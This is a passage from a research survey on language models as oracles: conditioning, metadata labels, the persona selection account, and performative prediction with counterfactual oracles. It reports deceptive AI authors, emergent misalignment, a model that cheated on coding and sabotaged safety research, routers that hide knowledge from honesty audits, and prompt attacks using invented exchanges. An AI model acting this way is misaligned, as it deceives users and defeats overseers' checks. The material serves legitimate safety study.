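An exceptionally strong game of chess would have come from human masters in 1990, but almost certainly from a computer by 2022. Hubinger and colleagues expect the same change in other fields, so that asking for an excellent answer increasingly leads a model to predict an AI author. They saw a possible hint of this when text-davinci-002 wrote an article about the future of AI and ended it by saying that an AI had written it. When they asked for the author at the top of the article, the model gave the name Sophia. They caution that this model's post-training may have made it more likely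 to describe itself as an AI.

If the predictor writes as an AI author, that author might be trying to mislead its readers, and a predictor that writes as a manipulative character fails the test on effects.

Hubinger and colleagues argue that this limits how improbable a condition can safely be. A sufficiently powerful deceptive AI could fake any observation, so they set its probability of producing the requested one close to 1. Let π be the probability the model gives to such an AI already existing, and h the probability that people produce the requested text. If the text appears, the probability that the AI produced it is about π / (π + h). If π is one in a million, this probability is 9% when h is one in 100,000 and 91% when h is one in 10 million. Adding endorsements, the remedy for parody, makes this problem worse because it lowers h without changing π.

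The argument is weakest in assuming that the AI would almost certainly produce this particular text. An AI able to fake a textbook may have no reason to. Hubinger and colleagues acknowledge that a lower probability would lower the limit accordingly. The argument also requires a model that assigns consistent probabilities to remote possibilities, and the model that accepted July snow in New York showed little sign of doing so. The argument remains speculative as a forecast about much stronger predictors.

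Most of the proposed remedies try to make AI authors less likely:

- The prompt could describe a disaster that has wrecked chip factories, or even a nuclear war that some researchers survive. This makes new AIs less likely but cannot exclude one that already exists, and the disaster is itself an improbable condition.
- Training only on older text lowers π, because powerful AI was less likely then. It also discards recent knowledge.
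- Developers could remove AI-written text from the training collection, in the hope that the model learns never to predict it. A few missed documents would undermine the lesson, and an AI could still persuade people to write what it wanted.
- The prompt could describe a world that builds its AIs by a safe method, but its author would need a good idea of what that method is.

Other remedies restrict the request. If the answer is a proof that a computer can check, nobody has to trust its author, but a proof cannot answer a question about mercury in a river. One could also split a problem into many modest requests, each of which people might plausibly fulfil. Nobody could then feed one answer into the next prompt, because a prompt containing many sudden results would itself be suspicious. And if each request independently has a 1% chance of leading the model to predict a deceptive AI, the chance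 of this happening at least once in a hundred requests is 63%. Asking the model how best to prompt it does not solve the problem, since that answer also needs a trustworthy author.

Their last suggestion is to ask the model only for what some conceivable group of people could write, since they accept that conditioning cannot safely draw out anything beyond that. A model used this way could still be very useful, but it would not be the superhuman system that the word "oracle" often suggests.

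### Labels that name the source

Several of these remedies depend on labels attached during training, which researchers have tested on real models. The idea follows from the sum over authors. An ordinary model has to infer each author's weight from the context, so a few sentences in the style of Reddit can make it continue in that style. *Steerable by Design* (Castillo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains that a model that receives the source as a separate input no longer needs those weights.

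Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, put each document's web domain in front of it for the first 90% of training. They left the domains out for the rest so that the model would also work without them. They then gave the 1.6-billion-parameter base model multiple-choice questions headed by different domains, including those of the trivia site Fact Monster and 4chan, a forum known for offensive posts. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

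| Address before the question | Easier science questions | Harder science questions | CommonsenseQA | OpenBookQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6 | 43.2 | 54.7 | 48.4 |
| 4chan | 66.7 | 41.1 | 53.6 | 47.8 |
| Fact Monster | 70.7 | 45.7 | 60.9 | 52.4 |

The trivia address raised the score on all four tests and the 4chan address lowered it, so the addresses did affect how reliable the answers were. With 1,000 questions per test, some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. The large gain on CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, may have occurred because Fact Monster suggests an author who knows the answer, or just because it suggests that a quiz is under way. The second explanation fits the paper's finding that, when the prompt already contained five solved questions, addresses invented to suit each of ten tests raised the average only from 56.7% to 57.2%.

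Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, found similarly small effects with models of 1.5 billion parameters. With five solved questions in the prompt, adding a matching web address raised the average from 47.8% to 48.3%. They also trained a model on documents labelled with a quality score from 0 to 5. Asking that model for quality 5 raised its average from 46.6% to 47.0%, barely above the 46.7% of a model trained without labels. The score measured educational value rather than truth, and the documents were already of high quality, so there was less difference in quality for the label to capture.

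Labels can help a model learn without teaching it which sources to trust. When Gao and colleagues replaced every address with a random string, the average score after training was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. The strings still grouped documents by source, which was enough. *Beyond URLs* (2025) reports that only fine-grained labels speed up training, which fits this account. Developers have begun to use labels at scale to speed up learning. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026), the report on a large open model, describes starting each training document with its type, language, domain and source for this reason.

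Labels also have a drawback when a question comes without one. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) reports experiments with artificial grammars in which training with labels made models worse at inferring the hidden source from a short context. This makes sense, because a model that is usually given the source has less need to infer it. Fan and colleagues saw a related pattern when they tested their address-trained model without an address. It beat the ordinary model by 1.1 points with five solved questions in the prompt, but by only 0.2 points with none.

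### When the label overrides the answer

Hubinger and colleagues advise developers to use only genuine labels in training, so that the model does not learn to treat later labels as possibly false. Jia and Wu (2026), in *Correct Labels Are Not Enough*, show that a model trained this way can follow a false label to a wrong answer. They fine-tuned three post-trained models on multiple-choice questions in which the note "Reward: 5" always appeared beside the right option. When they moved the note to a wrong option, the models chose that option 97% to 100% of the time. Without any notes, they still answered 72% to 78% of the questions correctly on average, so they had not lost the ability to answer. The effect was just as strong when a nonsense word replaced "Reward", and telling two of the models to ignore the notes made almost no difference.

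These notes marked individual answers, whereas a source label marks a whole document, so the comparison is loose. But models relied on the notes more when the notes had been more reliable in training. On a set of science questions, one model followed a misplaced note 5.3% of the time when notes had been right half the time in training, and 94.6% when they had always been right. Training on accurate labels gives a label more influence over the model's answers, but it also lets whoever writes the label in the prompt override what the model would otherwise have answered.

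Labels and other signs of credibility might also affect which claims a model absorbs during training, but in one experiment the source given for a claim made little difference to how far a model adopted it. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3.3 70B, a post-trained model, on thousands of documents that presented a false claim as true. Different versions of the documents attributed the claim to well-known people and institutions, to invented ones or to nobody in particular.

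An older experiment suggests the opposite. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, gave famous people random aliases and fine-tuned the base model Pythia on statements about who each alias was. One meaningless tag always marked true statements and another always marked false ones. The model could learn this from accompanying questions and answers. In a second round, with new aliases and no questions, it learned more from statements with the reliable tag. The effect was small, and on one kind of question the model did even better with a tag it had never seen, which the researchers could not explain. The tags were also perfect guides to accuracy, unlike a famous name on a real document.

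### Conditioning on a fact

Even if a prompt can only fix what a document shows, training might create a label that works more like a fact. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, attempted this with Qwen3-8B, a post-trained model. They had another model invent about ten thousand false facts, and generated several hundred documents for each that took the fact for granted. Then they fine-tuned Qwen on these documents, with the relevant fact in a "facts" tag before each one. They tested the model by putting a new false fact in the tag and asking simple questions about it. The share of answers that relied on the fact without citing the prompt rose from 9% before training to 86% after. The 9% is low partly because the original model nearly always cited the prompt when it went along with a fact.

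They also used a method that translates a network's internal activity into words, and searched the output for words such as "false" and "wrong". In the original model, these words appeared much more often when the tag contained false facts than when it didn't. In the trained model, they appeared no more often for false facts than for true ones. This is better evidence than the answers alone that the tag does more than make the model pretend to believe the facts. Ordinary prompts seem to do less. Slocum and colleagues found that a persuasive system prompt could make Llama use a false fact in its work, but the model often abandoned the fact when challenged, and its internal states still differed between the false fact and genuine knowledge.

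The tag does not fully overcome the limits of learning from observation, though. Every training document treated its fact as true, so the model would have learned the same thing whether the fact was true or everybody just wrote as if it were. The effect was also weaker when users pushed back, and for events after the end of the model's training data. For those events, the model tended to cite the prompt as its source instead of treating the fact as background knowledge.

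## The view that post-training selects a character who answers

A prompt conditions a model for one conversation. According to the persona selection model, which Marks and colleagues at Anthropic set out in February 2026, post-training does something similar for every conversation. This view builds on the simulator theorists' idea that a base model can write as many characters, and adds that post-training selects one of them, the Assistant, and refines it. If this is right, whether a chat system behaves like an oracle depends largely on what the Assistant is like, including how well informed and honest it is.

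Marks and colleagues hold that the Assistant's traits are a key influence on the replies, but they do not claim that these traits explain everything. They accept that post-training can teach skills that no character in the original text had, such as using the syntax for calling a software tool. They also think that post-training leaves a range of possible Assistants, so the preceding conversation still affects which one replies.

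### A chat as a transcript

Chat software still uses the dialogue format that developers used with base models, and adds markers for where each turn begins and ends. The model writes the Assistant's turn until it produces the end marker, and the software displays that text as the reply. When the user asks another question, the software gives the model the whole transcript, so the Assistant's earlier lines become evidence about its character. Some attacks exploit this by filling the prompt with invented exchanges in which the Assistant agrees to harmful requests.

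Because the reply is part of a document, a developer can also write its first few words. Marks and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 how it differed from other AI assistants, and wrote the opening of its private reasoning themselves, with a remark that it should not reveal its secret goal. The model continued with "making paperclips", the stock example of a dangerous goal in stories about AI. They think Anthropic's training is extremely unlikely to have encouraged that goal. More likely, the model filled in the sort of secret an AI in a story would have. A confession obtained this way is therefore poor evidence about the model.

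Occasionally the model does not respond as the Assistant at all. When a user's message was just the word "prompt" in curly brackets, which programmers use as a placeholder, Claude Opus 4.5 replied with the rest of a Python script. The message apparently looked more like part of a program than part of a conversation.

The account also explains some odd false answers. OpenAI's model o3 sometimes claims to have run code on its own MacBook Pro, and a Claude model running a vending business told a customer that it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a navy blue blazer. Such replies would be reasonable from a human programmer or shopkeeper but are false from a language model. A model that draws on human characters to fill in the Assistant character can easily give them anyway.

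Some mistakes come from the model rather than the character, though. If someone in a novel says that water boils at 50°C, the author may have wanted the character to be wrong, or may not know any better. Marks and colleagues think many of the strangest errors, such as wrong answers to altered riddles, are of the second kind, where the model is writing a competent Assistant but can't produce the right answer. This is plausible, but it means a wrong answer alone is hardly evidence against the account. Changing the training and seeing what else changes gives more useful evidence.

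### Fine-tuning as evidence about who is speaking

A stronger claim is that fine-tuning simply is conditioning. Let D be a set of training examples, each with a prompt xᵢ and a response yᵢ, and let z now stand for the kind of character who might be speaking as the Assistant. Bayes' rule gives

P(z | D) ∝ P(z) × Π_i P(yᵢ | xᵢ, z)

A character gains weight if it would have been likely to give the responses in the training set, and loses weight otherwise. The probability of an answer a to a new question q in context c is then the same mixture as before, with the new weights:

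P(a | q, c, D) = Σ_z P(z | q, c, D) × P(a | q, c, z)

*R²A* (2026), a paper on choosing personas for particular tasks, calls the first factor persona selection and the second persona realization. It treats the split as a description of behaviour, so the network need not have two separate parts.

On the strict version of the claim, training changes only the first factor, making some speakers more likely without changing what each of them would say. The 95% ceiling in the earlier example of careful and casual writers would therefore still apply after training, however many correct answers the developer used. If a post-trained model does better than its best-informed speaker would, training must have changed something other than how likely each speaker is. Marks and colleagues themselves think the strict version is somewhat too strong.

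Both the strict and loose versions of the claim predict that a training example's effect on other answers will depend on what the example implies about the speaker. Even a plain description of the speaker should change how the model answers. Berglund and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training a model on many paraphrases of a statement that an AI assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When they told the model to reply as Pangolin, it replied in German, although they had never trained it on a German reply.

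### Insecure code and old bird names

The best-known case is a 2025 experiment by Betley and colleagues. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which the response contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. In one task, a user wants help with a medical app, and the code in the response loads insurance details submitted by users, using a function whose manual warns against using it on untrusted data. The fine-tuned model then gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions that had nothing to do with code. In some, it expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The original GPT-4o almost never gave harmful or hostile answers to these questions.

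Some invented numbers show how conditioning could produce such a result. Suppose the Assistant has a 90% probability of being competent and helpful, 9.9% of being careless and 0.1% of being malicious. Without being asked, the competent character puts a flaw in 1% of its programs, the careless one in 20% and the malicious one in 80%. After one flawed program, the probability that the Assistant is malicious is only 2.7%, and carelessness is the most likely explanation. After three flawed programs in a row, the probability of malice rises to 39%, and after five to 91%.

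Now suppose the user asks for insecure code, perhaps for a class on security, and all three characters would be equally willing to write it. The flawed programs are then no evidence of which character is speaking, so the weights on the characters don't change. Experiments support this. When researchers trained on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to request it, the broad misbehaviour did not appear. Marks and colleagues report the same pattern in Anthropic's own training. A Claude model that learned to cheat on coding tasks also sabotaged safety research, unless the prompts had told it to cheat. These comparisons are stronger evidence than the original finding, because the responses are nearly the same in both conditions and only their meaning differs.

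One commenter on the essay objected that the persona account would have explained the opposite result just as well. Most people who write insecure code are badly taught rather than malicious, so a model that stayed friendly after the training would also have seemed to support the account. One of the essay's authors replied that the training code was unusually bad. About a sixth of the examples gave every user of a computer full access to a file, for no apparent reason. The author also argued that the model should be compared with itself before the training, which cancels out how rare malice is to begin with.

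The objection still has some force. In the invented example, the malicious character becomes more likely than the careless one only because it inserts flaws more consistently. If both inserted flaws 80% of the time, the careless character would stay 99 times as likely, however many flawed programs the model was trained on. The theory doesn't supply these rates, so it can't predict how far the behaviour should spread. Under the strict version, thousands of examples should also raise the probability of a malicious Assistant almost to 1, but most of the fine-tuned model's answers remained harmless. Fine-tuning seems to move a model in the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, but not by the predicted amount.

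Researchers have also looked for the character inside the network. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the base version of GPT-4o. This tool splits a network's internal activity into many separate features. Artificially activating one of these features pushed the original chat model towards misaligned answers more effectively than activating any other. In the base model's training text, this feature responded most strongly to quotations from morally questionable characters.

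Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, extended this to four open models. They made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time by activating single features, and they also brought misaligned models back almost to normal. They then searched a million web documents for text that activates these features and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. This makes a purely after-the-fact explanation less likely, since stories in the training text activate the same features that can switch the misaligned behaviour on and off.

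The bird-name experiment is the more interesting case for someone who wants true answers. Betley and colleagues trained a model to use archaic names for birds, and it then answered unrelated questions as though it were living in the 19th century. For example, it gave the number of US states as 38, which was correct from 1876 to 1889. The training data didn't mention states. On the persona account, the old names were evidence of when the speaker lived, and the model answered as such a speaker would. The commenter who thought the insecure-code result could be explained either way conceded that this result is harder to explain away.

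If fine-tuning works by changing how much weight a model gives each character, putting the same evidence in a prompt should have a similar effect. Berczi, Kim and colleagues tested this in *In-context learning alone can induce weird generalisation*, using harmless questions and answers about Adolf Hitler's life, such as his being born in Austria near the German border. None gave his name. With about six in the prompt, the post-trained model Llama 3.3 70B identified itself as Hitler half the time when asked biographical questions. Its score for acceptable answers fell from about 92 to 53 out of 100 on five unrelated questions, but only from 91 to 74 on a broader set of 38.

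They also fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on such facts and then tried to undo the effect by filling the prompt with normal AI answers. This recovered 68% of the lost score after two passes through the training data but only 14% after five, as one would expect if each pass adds evidence that the prompt has to outweigh.

But the bird names had essentially no effect in a prompt, even with 90 examples. Berczi and colleagues suggest that the facts must point to a well-known character to cause a shift, and that lists of birds don't point to anyone. That can't be the whole explanation, because fine-tuning on old bird names does change the speaker. So either prompting or fine-tuning, or both, must do something besides conditioning. A reader who tried to repeat the Hitler experiment found that Llama's answers often included a remark that the user seemed to be putting together a profile of somebody. The researchers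 agreed that a model given the facts in a prompt is mostly playing the role the user seems to want, and said that early tests suggest fine-tuning has a deeper effect.

### The Assistant among other characters

If post-training selects an existing character, the Assistant should resemble the characters a base model can already write. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for the Assistant among 275 roles, from editor and consultant to ghost and jester. They wrote five prompts for each role and asked three post-trained models the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 responses per role from each model. They averaged each model's internal activity over the responses that were in character, representing each role as a point in a high-dimensional space. Then they looked for the direction in which the roles differ most.

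In all three models, this direction ran from fantastical or bohemian characters to evaluators, analysts and consultants, with the ordinary Assistant almost at the evaluator end. The Assistant was somewhere in the middle of the other main directions. The researchers define the Assistant Axis as the difference between the Assistant's average activity and the average over all the roles. Pushing a model's activity along this axis, away from the Assistant, made it more likely to take on another identity completely. When the researchers told Qwen 3 32B to act as an economist and asked where it came from, it normally said that Alibaba had developed it in China, but after the push it said it had been born in São Paulo.

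To find out whether post-training creates the axis, Lu and colleagues gave the base version of Gemma 2 27B the responses that the post-trained version had written in character. The two models' main directions were nearly identical. This is weaker evidence than it seems that post-training didn't create the axis, because both models were given the same text, and any model that can distinguish a ghost's style from a consultant's might represent that text similarly.

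Lu and colleagues' other test is more convincing. They took the axis from the post-trained versions of Gemma and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they continued neutral openings such as "My job is to". Steering towards the Assistant end made the base models describe therapists, consultants and other helpful professionals more often, and people with a spiritual purpose less often. They conclude that the Assistant inherits mainly from helpful human characters and that post-training adds further associations, such as being an AI.

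They also found that post-training ties the models only loosely to this character. The models gave harmful answers 65% to 89% of the time when a prompt assigned them a harmful role, compared with 0.5% to 4.5% for the same kind of question without a role. In long simulated conversations, coding kept the models close to the Assistant, while emotional talk and philosophical questions about AI drew them away from it. How close a model was to the Assistant after each reply depended mostly on the user's latest message. A chat system could therefore answer reliably about a spreadsheet but much less reliably an hour into a conversation about its own nature.

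If the base model already contains the characters that post-training selects from, it should recognise them in what the post-trained model writes. Amram (2026) tested this prediction in *Base Models Can Detect Hidden Intentions that Prompted Classifiers Miss*. Amram gave the post-trained version of Olmo 3 7B a secret desire to harm the user, but told it to behave helpfully because it had no opportunity to do harm. The model then answered 300 everyday dilemmas, such as what to do after getting too much change in a shop. Filters removed any answer that looked harmful or unusual.

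Amram placed each of these answers in two transcripts, one headed by a description of an Assistant who secretly wants to harm the user and the other by a neutral description, and measured the probability the base model assigned to the answer in each. Summed over 30 answers, the difference between the two log-probabilities separated the secretly harmful model from the ordinary one with an AUC of 0.94. (The AUC is the chance that a set of answers from the harmful model scores higher than a set from the ordinary one, so guessing would give 0.5.) When Amram instead asked GPT-4.1 and the post-trained Olmo which of the two models had written the answers, they scored 0.48 and 0.36.

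So a description of a character changes the base model's predictions in much the same way as it changes the post-trained model's behaviour, even in details that readers miss. The experiment doesn't show that the Assistant itself came from pretraining, because the hidden desire was in a prompt and the base model was given a close paraphrase of it. When number sequences replaced the advice, the base model's predictions also could not distinguish a secret wish to harm from a secret wish for friendship.

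Two other results from 2026 fit the idea that post-training draws on what a model learned in pretraining. *Whether, Not Which* (2026) reports that classifiers can read emotion from the internal activity of base models as well as post-trained ones. Most theories on which post-training reuses earlier learning would predict this, so it gives little support to the persona account in particular. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) comes closer to supporting that account specifically. It describes an attempt to give a model's future Assistant certain values from the start of pretraining. At the end of pretraining, the model scored 52.1% on a test of those values and an ordinary model scored 49.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. Most of the gap appeared only after post-training, as we would expect if the values belong to a character that doesn't produce the replies until then.

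### Preferences in the predictions

A pure predictor that continues a story about a fair coin should make heads and tails equally likely. Marks and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a message in which a user flips a coin to decide which of two tasks to give it. Heads means working out the chance of rolling a seven with two dice, and tails means writing a program for poisoning a city's water supply. The message breaks off just before the user announces the result, so the model has to write the user's next word rather than the Assistant's. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time.

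They repeated this with five tasks that Claude prefers and five that it tends to avoid. They paired each preferred task with each avoided one and tested every pair twice, swapping which task went with heads, for 50 versions in total. The post-trained model consistently favoured the outcome that led to the preferred task, while its base model typically gave each outcome a probability of about 50%.

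The post-trained model's answer is a much worse forecast than the other one. For a fair coin, probabilities of 88% and 1% have an average log loss of 3.4 bits, while an even split has a loss of 1 bit. Post-training made the model's estimate of a chance event depend on what the Assistant would like to happen, a serious fault in anything meant to serve as an oracle. The experiment doesn't show how far the fault extends. A coin in an unfinished sentence is an unusual thing to forecast, and the model might do better if asked directly for the probability of heads.

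Another of their examples has no chat format. Given a numbered list titled as instructions for making anthrax, with the first step filled in, Claude Sonnet 4.5 changed the subject every time, whereas a predictor would have written the second step.

Studies that compare the internals of a base model and its post-trained version also find some features that exist only in the second. Many have to do with refusing requests, reacting to false information or answering questions about the model's emotions. In one of these studies, such features were under 1% of the total, but that figure may be too low. Marks and colleagues point out that features which carry over from pretraining may be easier to interpret, in which case researchers would find more of them than their true share.

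By contrast, when Marks and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 the words "Please write me a poem about cats" without chat formatting, it closed a quotation mark and some brackets, then wrote the settings of a Python notebook (a file format that combines code and text) instead of a poem. It apparently continued the request as if it were a line stored in such a file. The researchers say that without the chat format, post-trained models usually behave like base models and show no sign of having their own goals.

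The chat format doesn't explain the difference. The coin flip took place in a user's turn and the cat request had no turns, but the anthrax list had no turns either. The coin flip and the anthrax list each had a continuation that the Assistant would strongly object to, while nobody would object to notebook settings. This suggests that a model mostly predicts and departs from prediction where the Assistant's preferences are strong. The evidence is only a few examples from two different models.

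### What might lie behind the Assistant

Marks and colleagues compare several accounts of the system apart from the Assistant. In one, the network is like a computer's operating system, which runs the Assistant as a program and has no aims of its own. Taken strictly, this view implies that a post-trained model is still a pure predictor whose predictions have changed, and the coin flip example rules that out. A looser version allows small additions, such as a filter on certain content, and lets the Assistant's traits affect everything else the model writes. This version is consistent with both the coin flip and anthrax examples, but allowing for such effects makes it harder to test.

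The opposite extreme is the "shoggoth" view, named after an alien monster that a popular internet joke depicts behind a smiling mask. On this view, the network has its own goals and plays the Assistant only as long as this serves them. The cat poem counts against a strong form of this view, because a system with its own agenda would presumably have it outside chats too. The coin flip fits the view if the network has taken on the Assistant's preferences, but the worry was that the network's goals would differ from the Assistant's. *Why do we assume there is a "real" shoggoth behind the LLM?*, an essay on the same joke, rejects the premise. It describes a language model as a pile of masks, some easier to reach than others, and questions whether there is any evidence of a true identity underneath. A model can also play a shoggoth, but that role would be no more real than the friendly assistant.

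An intermediate possibility is that post-training might add a router, a simple mechanism for choosing which character speaks. If developers reward a model for keeping users engaged, it could learn to estimate when a user is getting bored and switch to a livelier character. The system would then pursue engagement even though none of its characters has that goal.

The router matters for truthfulness because it can make a system deceptive even when the character speaking is sincere. A model might have two characters: Alice, who is well informed up to 2025, and Bob, who has heard of nothing after 2020. Suppose developers train the model to answer questions well but to deny any knowledge of the 2024 Olympics. The model could learn to do this by making Alice lie, or by switching to Bob whenever the Olympics come up and letting Alice answer everything else. In the second case, Bob's "I don't know"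 is sincere, but the system has withheld information that it has. Someone who checked only whether the speaking character was honest would miss this.

A commenter on the essay suggested looking for this by training a classifier to detect lying characters from the network's internal activity, then checking whether it also detects the switch to Bob. If it didn't, audits based on the Assistant's honesty would have a blind spot. The commenter also asked why a router must be simple, when more post-training might produce a more sophisticated one. The essay's authors agreed that the pictures are points on a continuum.

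The model might also be writing a character who plays the Assistant, or a story in which a helpful Assistant later goes bad without having planned to. None of the observations so far rules these out, and Marks and colleagues say that the evidence doesn't clearly favour any of the proposed accounts.

### More reinforcement learning

The evidence for the persona account comes from models that got most of their abilities from predicting text, but developers are making post-training longer and more intensive. Much of the added training is reinforcement learning, which is based on rewards. Reinforcement learning can produce goal-directed behaviour without any characters. For example, networks that started from random settings and never saw a human game have learned to play chess and Go better than any person.

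Marks and colleagues give two reasons why language models might stay closer to their characters. Post-training may mostly bring out abilities that the base model already had, and adapting an existing character may be an easier way to earn the reward than building something new, much as evolution turned the same forelimb into wings and flippers. The evidence they cite on the first point is mixed. One study found that language models struggle to learn unfamiliar encryption schemes, while another found that small models trained on hard chess puzzles seem to acquire the skill from scratch. They judge that the persona account did not become a worse guide during 2025, when post-training grew substantially, but they are unsure whether that will last.

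*How does Reinforcement Learning Affect Models*, a critical essay, argues that the persona account will fail under enough reinforcement learning. Unlike training on example answers, which shows a model whom to imitate, reinforcement learning favours whatever works, whether or not any person would do it. The essay's main evidence is that, with enough reinforcement learning, models' written reasoning can become harder to read and less faithful to how they reach their answers. If training only made the model more like a helpful person, its reasoning should still look like a person's. The essay offers no measurements of its own and leaves open how much reinforcement learning it takes before the persona account fails.

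*I'm Bearish On Personas For ASI Safety*, another critique, accepts the account for current models but doubts that it extends to superhuman ones. A model can reason in a simple way by producing an answer, writing "wait", producing another and finally choosing the best, and this procedure isn't specific to any character. The character can still influence which answers the model produces and which one it chooses. But no text describes how a kind and honest superintelligence deals with concepts that people don't have, so the model would have to extrapolate, and the essay argues that there is no reason to expect it to extrapolate as humans would. A commenter replied that the dispositions strengthened throughout training are more likely to persist, for better or worse, and that a model won't suddenly notice that it has become superintelligent and look for a new character to imitate.

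A direct test of the persona account would train one model with increasing amounts of reinforcement learning and check at each stage how well the account predicts the model's behaviour. The closest result is in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), which reports that internal directions for character traits, extracted early in pretraining, still steer the same traits after every stage of post-training. Post-training could also have added new mechanisms that influence behaviour, and the result provides little evidence about training runs with far more reinforcement learning.

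Answers would not necessarily be less true if the persona account were weaker. Where a program can check answers, reward favours correct ones regardless of which character would have given them. The model can therefore become more accurate than any character in its training text, which conditioning alone does not allow. The risk of false answers is greater where nobody can check them. One commenter on the persona essay, who expects heavy reinforcement learning to distort the Assistant rather than replace it, thinks the meaning of words like "honest" may shift first. If convenient phrasing and confident guesses earn reward, the model may come to treat them as compatible with honesty, and the Assistant would still describe itself as honest.

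## The view that an oracle must ignore the effects of its answers

Training can reward accuracy directly when a program can check the answers. But a forecast is checked only after people have had time to act on it, so it may turn out right because somebody published it, like the "yes" that starts a run in the earlier bank example. On the view in this section, rewarding accuracy is safe only if the oracle has no incentive to influence the outcomes it predicts.

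### Accuracy through influence

Researchers call the general phenomenon performative prediction. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) focuses on cases where a prediction changes the thing it is about, which can make it false or self-fulfilling. In *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, Hardt (2026) gives the examples of people clicking on what a website ranks highly, which confirms the ranking, and drivers following a traffic forecast and jamming the road it recommends, which makes the forecast false.

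Even arbitrary predictions can have this effect. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026) reports an experiment in which an AI repeatedly predicted whether each of 201 people would take one box or two in a game. The AI followed a fixed policy and never learned from the results. The players' choices still shifted over time, depending on the policy, and the predictions became more accurate because the players had changed. Someone who saw only the AI's record might have concluded that it was good at predicting people.

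An oracle that picks forecasts for their expected score could exploit such effects. Normally, forecasters avoid dishonesty by using a proper scoring rule, under which a forecaster who can't affect the outcome does best by reporting their real probabilities. Log loss is one such rule. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that the guarantee fails when the forecast can affect the outcome. In their example, a newspaper's AI announces a probability p of a bank run, and the actual probability then becomes

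f(p) = p − 1.5 × (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

Three forecasts of the probability of a run are self-consistent, meaning that they are still right after readers have reacted to them. If the AI announces 10%, the probability is 10%, and the same is true of 60% and 90%.

With this formula, an oracle that minimised its expected log loss would announce about 97% rather than any of these. That forecast would make the actual probability about 94%, and the expected loss would be 0.36 bits, compared with 0.47 bits for an honest forecast of 10% or 90%. The best-scoring forecast is therefore slightly wrong, and it very probably causes the failure of a bank that would probably have survived a forecast of 10%. The oracle lowers its expected loss by making the outcome more certain, because near-certain events are easier to predict.

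Changing the scoring rule helps only in special cases. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper rule sometimes rewards a forecast that isn't self-consistent, even when exactly one self-consistent forecast exists. For yes-or-no questions, some rules can make the error arbitrarily small, but only by making accuracy far more important at some probabilities than at others. With three or more outcomes, no proper rule can make the error arbitrarily small.

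### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose to leave the scoring rule alone and change which answers it applies to. Their counterfactual oracle depends on a random event, E, which they call an erasure. When E happens, nobody sees the answer. An automatic system records it, waits for the outcome and scores the oracle. When E doesn't happen, the operators give the oracle a reward of zero, shut it down and only then read the answer. The reward is

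R = I_E × S(F, o)

F is the quantity the oracle is asked about, o is the oracle's answer, and S is a proper scoring rule such as −(F − o)². I_E is 1 if the erasure happens and 0 if it doesn't. The best answer is the expected value of F if nobody reads the answer.

Suppose someone asks an oracle what a company's share price will be next week. The price will be around $40 if nobody publishes a forecast, but a forecast of $0 from a trusted oracle would bankrupt the company. An oracle scored on every answer could answer "$0" and get a perfect score. Now suppose the operators hide 1% of answers at random.

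- If people read the answer, "$0" still bankrupts the company, but the reward is zero, as it would be for any other answer.
- If the answer is hidden, the company carries on as usual and the price ends up at, say, $41. An answer of "$0" then scores −1,681, while "$40" scores −1.

The oracle therefore does best to say "$40", and 99% of the time people get to read that answer.

*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) explains the design with a diagram whose arrows run from causes to effects. An oracle can have an incentive to change the state of the world only if a chain of arrows leads from the world to the reward. It can act on that incentive through its answer only if an arrow also leads from the answer to the world.

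| Setting | Answer → world | World → reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary oracle | Present | Present |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer read | Present | Cut |
| Counterfactual oracle, answer hidden | Cut | Present |

The oracle has no incentive to change the world when people read its answer. If the answer is hidden, the oracle would still score better in a more predictable world, but it has no way to make the world more predictable.

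The diagram covers a single question. If the oracle also sought reward on later questions, it could use its answer to make those questions easier, so Armstrong and O'Rourke require each episode to end with its own reward. They also need an automatic scorer that the answer can't corrupt, which limits what people can ask. For example, the oracle can usefully answer "Will this medical treatment work?" only if somebody tests the treatment after an erasure.

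In *Contest* (2019), Armstrong offered $1,000 for safe and useful questions to ask an oracle, and gave one way around this limit. Suppose a funder wants to know which of a million research projects to support. The funder commits to picking two projects at random whenever the oracle's answer is hidden, funding both for a year, and judging which did better. The oracle then predicts which project would most consistently beat the others.

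In the discussion of the contest, one commenter proposed asking the oracle for the most useful message that the operators would write to their past selves after a week without an answer. The commenter then noticed that if operators chained such messages together to see further ahead, a hostile AI that arose years later in the world without answers could write the last message, and the chain would deliver it to the present. Hubinger and colleagues' worry about text from AI authors therefore applies here too, even though the oracle itself has no motive to manipulate anyone. The commenters agreed that operators could break the chain by not using oracles for a while after each erasure, though a hostile AI that arose within a single oracle's range could still get a message through.

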